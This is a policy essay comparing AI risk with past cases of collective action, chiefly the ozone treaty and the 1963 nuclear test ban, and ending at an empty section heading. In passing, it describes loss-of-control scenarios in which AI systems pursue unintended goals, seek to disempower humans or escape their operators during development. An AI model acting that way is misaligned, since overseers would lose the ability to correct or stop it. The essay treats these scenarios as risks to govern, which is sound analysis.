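# How advanced AI risk compares with past cases of successful action against catastrophe

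## What is being compared, and the five conditions

Societies have a mixed record against large dangers that experts saw coming. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, thirteen years after two chemists described the hazard in a paper. An early scientific paper on climate change dates from 1896, and emission cuts still fall short of what governments say is needed. People who argue about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite both cases, usually to support opposite conclusions.

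People who want international action on AI tend to cite past successes. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, named the ban on bioweapons and the rebuilding of the ozone layer as crises that leaders had dealt with together, in a statement carried by Look to the Stars' *Global Leaders Sign Elders Open Letter Calling for Bold Action*. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives a longer list in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), which includes climate change as a threat that states with very different world views found ways to tackle. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, calls the climate response enormous compared with the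 response to AI, but still judges that "none of it is enough".

So naming a precedent settles little. One has to ask which features of the successful cases made action possible, and whether AI shares them.

### The danger, and who builds the systems

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until its output scores well on examples and tasks. Because they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, they cannot simply read off what it will do in a new situation. Most of the hardware for this work is in two countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Some developers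 release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter.

Two dangers matter most for the comparison. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or designing a biological weapon. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI help might do what used to take a team of experts and a large budget. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. This could happen through misalignment, where a system pursues goals that differ from what its makers wanted, even though they meant no harm.

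Some people in the AI industry share both worries. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, listed loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks in a September 2026 essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. A month later, a commission of health experts convened by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, described AI systems that form their own subgoals and begin trying to disempower humans. The journal's editorial called the likelihood low and the possible harm apocalyptic, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The Korea Times cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's much higher estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years.

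Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harms that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for harms that permanently destroy humanity's potential. The distinction matters when drawing on history because people can learn from a catastrophic harm and improve their safeguards, but not after an existential one.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on building or releasing more capable AI. Restraint can range from a slower release to a ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. A warning shot is an event that reveals a larger future danger without being the catastrophe itself.

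### Mobilization and its kinds

Mobilization means sustained action by governments, firms and publics that commits money or binding rules to reducing a danger. Statements of concern do not count, so the definition excludes the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments recognised that many AI risks are international. It also excludes the voluntary codes that European governments adopted in response to the early ozone warnings, and that Sunstein (2007) classes as symbolic in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The climate response qualifies, although it came too late and was too small, because it includes hundreds of billions of dollars of spending and disclosure rules that bind Australian listed companies, according to the Ethics Centre.

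The word covers four rather different demands:

- Restricting a product: its makers have to sell less of it or none, and its users have to switch or go without.
- Limiting rivals: states or companies each give up something they want, on condition that the others do the same. A bargain of this kind needs verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep it.
- Funding a search: a government pays specialists to find out where a danger lies, and nobody has to stop doing anything.
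- Repairing systems by a deadline: the owners of faulty equipment fix it before a known date, mostly at their own expense and for their own protection.

Proposals for AI mix these demands. The Korea Times article, for example, calls for checks against covert development, which are part of a bargain between rivals, and for independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, which is closer to a search. A precedent for meeting one kind of demand is weak evidence that the other can be met.

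### Four successes and a late case

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that were used to cool refrigerators and propel spray cans. High in the atmosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a convention on the problem in 1985. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts that it provided for research and monitoring but included no controls. Two years later, governments added binding controls in the Montreal Protocol.

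Nuclear tests in the air spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites. This became widely known in 1954, when an American test in the Pacific sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, and France and China did not join the agreement.

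In 1980 a team that included the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, argued that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers later pressed for a systematic survey of objects that pass near the Earth, and in 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of those more than a kilometre across.

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers were at risk of reading the year 2000 as 1900 (the "Y2K" fault). Firms and governments searched for and fixed the fault during the 1990s, and few serious failures followed.

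Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas warms the planet, and in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 industrialised countries accepted their first binding limits on emissions. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that negotiators used the Montreal Protocol as their model, but that the climate regime has failed to produce the necessary cuts.

| Case | Kind of action | First warning | Decisive act |
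|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Restricting a product | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol |
| Nuclear tests in the air | Limiting rivals | 1954 | 1963, test-ban treaty |
| Asteroids | Funding a search | 1980 | 1998, NASA's survey goal |
| Y2K | Repairing systems by a deadline | 1971 | 1998, US federal council to oversee repairs |
| Climate change | Restricting a product | 1896 | None yet; first binding limits in 1997 |

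The dates of first warning are less clear-cut than they look. The 1971 article on two-digit years had few readers, and alarm over Y2K became general only after 1993. The century-long gap for climate change is also somewhat misleading, since the scientific consensus is much younger than the 1896 paper. Counting from 1988, when governments set up their scientific panel on climate, it took nine years to reach Kyoto, compared with thirteen from the first ozone paper to Montreal. By that measure, governments reached a climate agreement at a respectable speed, but they did not achieve the emissions reductions.

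### The five conditions

Writers who explain the ozone success repeatedly cite the same few circumstances. Each one needs a test, because without one it will fit almost any case in hindsight.

A vivid signal is an event or finding that people without training can grasp and connect with harm to themselves. The test is whether people changed what they bought, or what they demanded of legislators, because of it. In the case of ozone depletion, Sunstein stresses that skin cancer is easy to picture and that the loss of a protective shield makes a strong image. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the first warnings, years before anyone had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, so a vivid signal need not be a single dramatic event. Climate change had plenty of press coverage by the time Sunstein wrote, but he found no comparable shift in what Americans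 bought.

The cheap remedy is the condition that Sunstein thinks mattered most. Dangers that cross borders invite free riding, since every country gains from the efforts of the others and would rather not pay for its own. How bad this gets depends on the sums, and there are three possibilities:

1. A country gains from paying for the remedy even if nobody else does.
2. It gains only if the others pay too, in which case a treaty can help.
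3. It loses even if everyone takes part.

Sunstein puts the United States in the first position on ozone and, going by influential estimates of the time that he does not endorse, in the third on Kyoto. The test is therefore whether the countries that matter most believe they are in the first position, or at least in the second. For AI, the losses from acting would have to include the gains in income, health and knowledge that restraint would delay or prevent.

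The "few producers" condition is met when a small number of firms or governments control so much of the supply that their consent would be nearly enough for action to succeed. In the late 1970s DuPont alone had a quarter of the CFC market, according to Dialogue Earth, and the United States accounted for almost half of world use. Newcomers must also be unable to replace that supply quickly. DuPont warned that CFC production might move to countries outside the agreement. Fossil fuels meet neither requirement, because almost every household and business burns them or buys from someone who does.

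An alternative for industry to sell is a substitute that gives users most of what the hazardous product or practice gave them and that its makers can sell at a profit. The profit matters most, and the companies that stand to lose the old trade should expect to earn it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont chose a leading replacement in 1976 and patented a manufacturing process in 1980. But the United States banned most CFC aerosols between those dates, in 1978, and Sunstein thinks such early restrictions gave American firms a strong reason to innovate. The substitute was therefore, to some extent, a result of mobilization as well as a cause of it.

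Scientific agreement is present when assessments that opposing sides accept as authoritative identify the same cause and direction of harm, even if they differ on the amount. A 1986 international review of the ozone evidence met this condition and helped prepare the way for the Montreal Protocol. But the American aerosol ban came eight years before that review, while the industry still disputed the link to ozone loss, and Dialogue Earth concludes that uncertainty need not block effective action. Climate science clearly meets the condition, yet the necessary emissions cuts have not followed. Taken alone, this condition looks the least decisive of the five.

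A checklist drawn from successes can mislead, because the same conditions may also have been present where action failed. This one also relies heavily on a single success. Climate change offers a way to test it. Like ozone depletion, climate change involves long-lived gases, many source countries and a need for American participation, so the features the two problems share cannot explain why they turned out differently.

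### The views on AI

People who compare AI with these cases divide roughly as follows.

- AI can follow the ozone agreement. A few companies and countries make the hazardous product, and governments can start with modest rules and tighten them as evidence comes in.
- AI can follow the 1963 test ban. Rivals who distrust each other can still give up the most dangerous activity when each fears it and can check on the others; Greminger's appeal to a shared instinct for self-preservation is close to this.
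- An expert programme is enough. Specialists with a budget, and perhaps a deadline, can find and fix the problem as they did with asteroids and Y2K, without a mass movement or a ban.
- AI will repeat the delay on climate change. The costs of restraint come early and fall on powerful industries, while the harm stays disputed or distant until late.
- No precedent fits. CFCs did not improve from one year to the next, and neither they nor asteroids could work against the people trying to contain them.
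- No mobilization is needed, or at least not the kind now on offer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, with people and organisations mostly in control, and consider superintelligence as usually conceived an incoherent idea. The historian Niall Ferguson objects from another direction: Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, expects disasters that AI makes possible, yet regards the sudden agreement on slowing down as a sign that rational decision-making has stopped.

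## The view that AI can follow the ozone agreement

People who hold this view point to the structure of the CFC industry. A dozen or so companies made the gases, most of them in the United States, Europe and Japan, and each could expect to lose customers to a competitor if it stopped alone. A treaty that bound them all removed that worry. They see frontier AI as similar, because each developer can argue that it cannot slow down while the others carry on. If a treaty changes what each developer can expect from the rest, rivals can comply with it without trusting one another very much.

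Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin make this case in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of their podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. Both are from the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that criticises how technology companies release their products. Their guest is Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who worked out much of the chemistry of the ozone hole. The hosts imagine "a Montreal Protocol for AI", in which governments regulate their own companies, the companies share what they know about risks, and an international group of experts supplies technical assessments. They also want to challenge the belief that nobody can change AI's course, which the Center's *From Ozone to AI* calls one of the most dangerous myths about the future.

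Others rely less on the precedent. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes moving the most advanced AI research into a single international body and forbidding it elsewhere, cites the switch from CFCs to safer chemicals. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) lists the Montreal Protocol alongside the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. He claims only that the precedents make a halt conceivable, and he warns against concluding that it would be routine.

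### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, though nobody had yet observed any loss. Solomon recalls that the early forecast was a change of about 5% in a hundred years. Although that sounds like a danger people would ignore, CFCs were used mainly in spray cans, which had easy substitutes such as stick deodorant. Americans had bought 2.9 billion spray cans in 1973, but they began switching to other products before the federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

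CFC manufacturers resisted by paying for rival research, hiring lobbyists and telling Congress that a ban would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to *Lessons from Ozone*, an essay that lists Edward Parson's and Sharon Roan's histories of the case as its references. In 1975 DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs only if a worldwide scientific consensus emerged and regulators acted. According to the essay, the company presumably expected neither.

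Diplomats began work long before the industry dropped its opposition. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the United Nations Environment Programme convened a meeting in 1977 that agreed on a plan of action, and a working group started drafting a convention in January 1982. The governments could not agree on controls, so they left them out of the Vienna Convention, the framework they signed on 22 March 1985, to be settled later. A few countries, including Canada, the United States and the Nordic states, also proposed a resolution calling for talks on a binding protocol.

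In May 1985, two months after the signing in Vienna, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the ozone hole. The discovery came too late to explain why governments started negotiating, but it may well explain why they finished so quickly. Solomon calls the hole a massive driver. But scientists were still arguing about its cause when the talks ended, and Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later stressed that governments had accepted real costs based on a theory.

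Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. Its original terms required cuts in production of 20% and then 50% by the end of the 1990s, which went beyond the freeze that Solomon describes. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

Some 25 countries first signed the ozone agreement in 1987, as Solomon says in a podcast episode about it. The episode's web page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), wrongly says that representatives of all 198 UN member nations came together to sign. The smaller number is more encouraging for AI, because it means that the agreement needed only most of the large producers at the start, plus a reason for everyone else to join.

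### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont supported some kind of treaty before Montreal, but promised to phase out CFCs only after governments had signed one. In 1986, it and the industry's trade group accepted that a treaty might limit the growth of CFC production. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had found thinner ozone over populated northern latitudes as well, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

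Competition largely explains the first step. Only Americans had turned away from spray cans, so American manufacturers lost sales at home. European manufacturers, by Solomon's account, kept their home sales and also sold to India and other developing countries. Environmental groups were also going to court to force further controls. A second round of rules that applied only in the United States would have put American manufacturers at a greater disadvantage, whereas a treaty would hold the Europeans to the same limits.

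The second step had more to do with what DuPont could sell next. CFCs were an old product by then, and many firms could make them. The replacements were harder to make, so a company with DuPont's market share, patents and research staff could expect fewer competitors and higher prices. Maxwell and Briscoe argue mainly on this basis that DuPont stood to gain from international rules.

Sources disagree about how ready DuPont was to replace CFCs. *Lessons from Ozone* implies that the company was bluffing, because it had called alternatives impossible for years and then announced workable ones shortly after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Solomon calls the idea that firms had substitutes "in their back pocket" an urban myth. The two accounts are consistent if DuPont had a substitute chemical and a patented method by 1980, but no reason to pay for the remaining work while CFCs sold well.

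Solomon adds that the companies feared people with skin cancer might one day sue them, and that CFCs earned too little to be worth a long fight. She says that there "just wasn't a big positive for them in staying in the game". Nobody can say how much each motive counted, since by 1988 they all favored the same decision. The case appeals to people who think about AI because none of these motives required DuPont to become public-spirited.

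The same sequence could happen with AI. A national law could put one country's developers at a disadvantage, which would give them a reason to want the same law everywhere. Raskin suggests that China might go first, rather than the United States, as most people who imagine this assume. If China's leaders became convinced that more powerful systems would be uncontrollable, they could ban them at home, and other countries would then have less to fear from agreeing to the same limits. He admits that he does not know how believable this is. A national AI ban could also give other countries a military advantage, whereas the American aerosol ban only left Europe free to sell more spray cans.

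### How the treaty worked, and what its AI counterparts would be

Harris and Raskin most want to copy the gradual start. They would have governments sign many small framework agreements, each giving officials and engineers a standing place to meet, and add to them over time. In support, Solomon says that after Montreal, once engineers from different companies were talking to each other, firms were ready within about three years to go well beyond the freeze. The structure also kept working after public interest faded. In 2016, the parties amended the treaty in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Few Americans were paying attention, but manufacturers and environmental groups both lobbied for the amendment, and in 2022 the US Senate approved it by the two-thirds majority that treaties need.

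Some of the strongest supporters of an AI treaty reject a gradual start. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that states may prefer smaller first steps but advises against them, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. The disagreement is about how much time there is to act. Eleven years passed between the first warning about ozone and a framework agreement without controls, and the damage in the meantime, though serious, was of a kind that the atmosphere could slowly repair. Grey and Segerie recommend borrowing from the ozone protocol, but they give AI's faster pace as one reason copying it may not be enough.

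The gradual start was closely tied to the parties' power to tighten the controls later. The parties to the Montreal Protocol review the controls at least every four years, after panels of experts report on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and the available technologies and their costs. The panels set out options but do not recommend policy. The organisers recruited engineers from industry for the technology panel because the newest work on substitutes had not yet appeared in journals.

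The usual AI counterpart is a cap on the computation a developer may use to train a model, which several people have proposed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on training above a set level. The treaty draft published with the book bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, well below what frontier developers already use, and requires developers to report runs as small as a hundredth of that size. It also allows limits to be revised much faster, because the head of a new international agency could change the cap immediately where delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it.

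Unlike a cap on CFCs, however, a cap on computation would have to tighten over time just to hold AI capability where it was. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a fixed cap, because developers would find better data and more efficient methods. The same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, whereas a ton of CFC did the same damage in 1995 as in 1987. Scher proposes banning research on better methods as well, but concedes that verifying such a ban looks hard and is one of the plan's weak points.

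Montreal tightened its limits over time, whereas Finke proposes a cap on AI that governments would raise in steps as the danger receded. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set the conditions for development to continue safely. Meanwhile, a state could leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, roughly the time that the fastest builder of a frontier data centre has needed so far. Montreal requires a year's notice. The agreements differ because governments that limited AI would mostly hope to resume development, while nobody who signed Montreal in 1987 hoped to return to CFCs. Neither Montreal nor any of the other treaties that Finke surveyed lists conditions that would end the whole agreement.

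The trade rules gave other countries their reason to join. Parties could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and they restricted imports from those countries of goods containing CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and more of both as membership grew. This reversed the usual incentive to let others pay, at least for countries that bought CFCs or exported refrigerators.

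This device has a close AI counterpart. Under the same treaty draft, countries inside the agreement could normally buy AI chips from one another, with the agency tracking each sale, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. So would sales of the machines that make the chips. Scher thinks this is practical because, by his rough and admittedly speculative count, only about three factories make the chips' main component. Whoever controls chips could therefore give outsiders much the same choice as the Montreal Protocol did. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement also lists sanctions and asset restrictions, and it recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations, as a last resort, against facilities that are developing superintelligence. Nobody threatened military action against CFC plants. The ozone negotiators could tolerate a few holdouts because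 each added only a little to the total damage, whereas MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

The same belief makes it hard to copy the concessions to poorer countries. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries start their cuts ten years later than others, and from 1990 richer countries paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes through a Multilateral Fund. China and India had been understandably sceptical, since rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, but the fund helped persuade both to join. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. Donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and decisions need a majority of each group.

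A ten-year delay would make little sense in a treaty against superintelligence, because countries with the extra time could carry on the forbidden activity. The treaty draft therefore sets the same limits for every party. A fund for poorer countries would be easier to copy. Grey and Segerie suggest economic arrangements for countries or companies that safety rules would put at a disadvantage, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* refers to distributing the benefits of safe AI worldwide. These are still aims more than mechanisms. The treaty draft has states pay fixed shares of the agency's inspection budget, but leaves help with beneficial uses of AI to voluntary contributions. Under the ozone agreement, funding for poorer countries was an obligation, and *Lessons from Ozone* describes it as the most effective part of the design.

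Enforcement under the Montreal Protocol is fairly gentle. Countries report their own figures each year, and a committee of ten parties reviews the figures, names countries that have fallen behind and arranges help for them. The system has failed at times. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, which had been banned since 2010, and investigators traced them to illegal production in China, which then took some action against it. Other countries can eventually detect an illegal gas by measuring the air, but a secret training run may leave no such trace. Proposals for AI therefore rely on inspectors, chip registers and informants, methods drawn more from arms control than from Montreal. The treaty draft's preamble cites arms control and non-proliferation agreements as its precedents.

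### Whether AI has a CFC to replace

The most serious objection is that CFCs were one replaceable input. People wanted refrigerators and spray deodorant, and did not care which gas was in them. AI customers are paying for general capability, which is also the source of the danger. Scher himself notes that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous. He also contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia, a maker of AI chips, then worth $4 trillion. The first figure is annual trade and the second is the value of a company's shares, so they are not directly comparable. Scher guesses that the AI industry is roughly thirty times larger than the CFC industry was. Even on that estimate, AI companies have far more to defend than DuPont had.

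Solomon shares the doubt. She says chemical firms could imagine making money from something else, but AI companies are focused on the enormous sums they expect to make, so moving them will probably take more public pressure. Harris and Raskin reply that no company looks for an alternative until someone forces it to. They cite an example from Solomon's book, the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%. The industry protested that this was impossible, then met the target a little late with the catalytic converter.

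The example shows that companies' claims of impossibility deserve suspicion. It does less to answer the objection, because a catalytic converter reduces a car's pollution without making the car less useful. The equivalent for AI would be a technique that removed most of the danger and kept the capability. Finke describes one candidate, a research programme that would extract the algorithms inside a trained model and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. If it worked on frontier models, developers would have something like the chemical industry's replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals to sell. It is still a research agenda, and the chemical industry was much further along with its replacements when the ozone agreement was signed in 1987.

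Another reply is that users need not give up much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's full proposal, would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* likewise claims that its proposal would leave most AI development alone. This partly meets users' needs but offers developers less, because they already sell those applications. DuPont could expect the ozone treaty to create a market for its new products, whereas a frontier developer would have to give up its next product and could only keep selling its existing ones.

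Scher's own reply, which concerns governments more than companies, is that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy the country that built it along with the rest. If that is right, the enormous prize that seems to set AI apart from CFCs does not exist, and a government would lose very little by not building one. This answers the objection only for people who already accept that the builder could not control the system. A government that expects to keep control will see a prize worth racing for, and Scher grants that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous in the way that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are.

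## The view that AI can follow the 1963 nuclear test ban

The American and Soviet governments both thought nuclear weapons were worth racing for, but in August 1963 they agreed to stop testing them in the air. People who want the United States and China to limit AI find this encouraging because the two governments were enemies. Neither trusted the other or gave up the wider arms race. After years of public protest, they stopped one activity that harmed them both, and each could check for itself whether the other had stopped.

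Several recent writers reason about AI in a similar way. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint requires each side to be confident enough that the other is constrained, which is a lower bar than trust. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has worked on nuclear disarmament, appeals to self-interest, writing that no state gains from anyone building a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026).

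Supporters of this view differ on what governments should sign. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that inspects chemical weapons, want AI governed as other global risks have been. In a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson rejected voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries, and asked for binding rules agreed worldwide. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed, asks for an agreement on clear, verifiable limits by the end of 2026.

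In an essay for Persuasion, Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to develop superintelligence. The two camps overlap, since Robinson also signed the call for a ban described in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

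Miotti grants that an agreement looks unlikely today, but says people thought the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. That record is weaker support than it sounds, because it includes several near misses. *Cold War to Code War*, published by his own organisation, ControlAI, lists those of 1962, 1983 and 1995 to show how much risk the world was accepting. The 1968 non-proliferation treaty was also an unequal deal, which Scher describes as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons and everyone else use nuclear power. A ban on superintelligence could not copy that deal, because no country would be allowed to keep a superintelligence. The test ban is a closer match, since it put the same limits on every party.

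### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activity, including the supply of raw materials. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which did not test a bomb of its own until 1949, wanted the American bombs destroyed first.

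ControlAI presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative that would have prevented the world's nuclear close calls, but scholars tend to treat it as a warning. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they blame the plan's failure on rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One study in her review concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

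Testing became a public issue eight years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers expected, and fallout spread far beyond the area closed to shipping. The fallout hit the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, and the radio operator died that September. A petition that began with local groups in Tokyo gathered more than 30 million signatures. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within five weeks.

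Organised protest in the United States grew more slowly. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, ran newspaper advertisements and held rallies. Measurements of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth made the danger easy for parents to picture.

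The nuclear powers first tried stopping without a treaty. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of some 180 monitoring posts could detect all but small explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating. Nothing obliged them to keep to the pause, and France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would resume testing. Its new series included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed testing underground within weeks and in the air the next spring, and there were more nuclear explosions in 1962 than in any other year.

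Protest revived too. On 1 November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought out some 50,000 American women by its own estimate.

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, and Soviet commanders nearby might easily have responded with nuclear weapons. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy. The Soviets withdrew their missiles in return for American offers to remove missiles from Turkey and never invade Cuba.

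Talks on a complete test ban had stalled over inspections. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In July Khrushchev dropped his objection to a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

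### Protest, crisis and interest

Historians divide the credit differently. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), a history of the disarmament movement, gives much of it to the protesters. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) covers the debate only up to 1960, so it is better evidence on how fear of fallout led to the moratorium than on the treaty. Toshihiro Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* (2020) that the debate made the test ban, which governments had first proposed as arms control, a measure against pollution as well.

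There is good evidence that protest mattered. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and later helped campaign for the Senate's approval. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling much of the credit for persuading the president. But Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Kennedy had offered one in August 1962, and Khrushchev refused both times. Protest can explain why the Americans kept making the offer, but it explains much less about why the Soviets finally accepted, because Khrushchev faced no independent movement at home. Some of his scientists did favour a partial ban, including Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

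The Cuban missile crisis came between the last refusal and the acceptance, so it probably contributed to the change. But it cannot have been enough on its own, because the two sides spent the following winter arguing about inspections as before.

Strategic interest was a large part of why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the ban. By the end of 1962 both countries had completed large series of tests in the air, and they could go on developing weapons underground. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, which was building a bomb and opposed the treaty. Kennedy worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might be able to build them by the 1970s, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. A country that signed the ban would find it harder to develop a first bomb.

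On this reading, the governments' own interests explain most of the treaty's terms, though protest had made tests in the air worth giving up. If AI followed the same pattern, a strong American movement could push Washington to offer a limit, but China's leaders would need their own reasons to accept it. The Korea Times describes a path from voluntary pledges between AI laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body. The nuclear powers also began with a voluntary moratorium, but it lasted less than three years, which is a reason for caution about starting with pledges.

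### What the treaty left alone

The treaty did not limit how many weapons a country had or how powerful they were. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, though the later ones were all underground. By later estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to around 40,000 in the mid-1980s. France kept testing in the air until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the air until 1980. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

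The test ban addressed the visible harm, fallout, but mostly left the danger of nuclear war in place. The weapons laboratories lost fairly little, and the protest movement shrank once people no longer feared for their children's milk. Still, fallout was a danger in its own right, and the treaty removed most of it. The treaty may also have made later agreements easier. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) lists the test ban and non-proliferation as regimes that states eventually established after the Baruch Plan had failed. Although these agreements came in sequence, it is hard to show that one caused the next.

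The closest AI equivalent would be a ban on releasing dangerous models. Outsiders notice releases, as they noticed fallout, and governments have already concentrated on them. Miotti writes in Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and that the Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of models before deployment. Under a ban on release alone, a developer could still train stronger models and use them privately, including to speed up its own AI research, much as the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. Miotti's objection is different. He considers reviews and export controls far too weak because the leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, which he thinks is a much worse threat than cyberattacks.

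A ban on releasing AI systems could leave more of the danger in place than the test ban did. A warhead improved through underground testing would still do no harm unless someone fired it, by decision or by mistake. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could start doing harm inside the company, before anyone had decided to release it. A release ban would do very little against loss of control during development, though it would do a good deal against misuse by customers.

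### Why verification decided the scope

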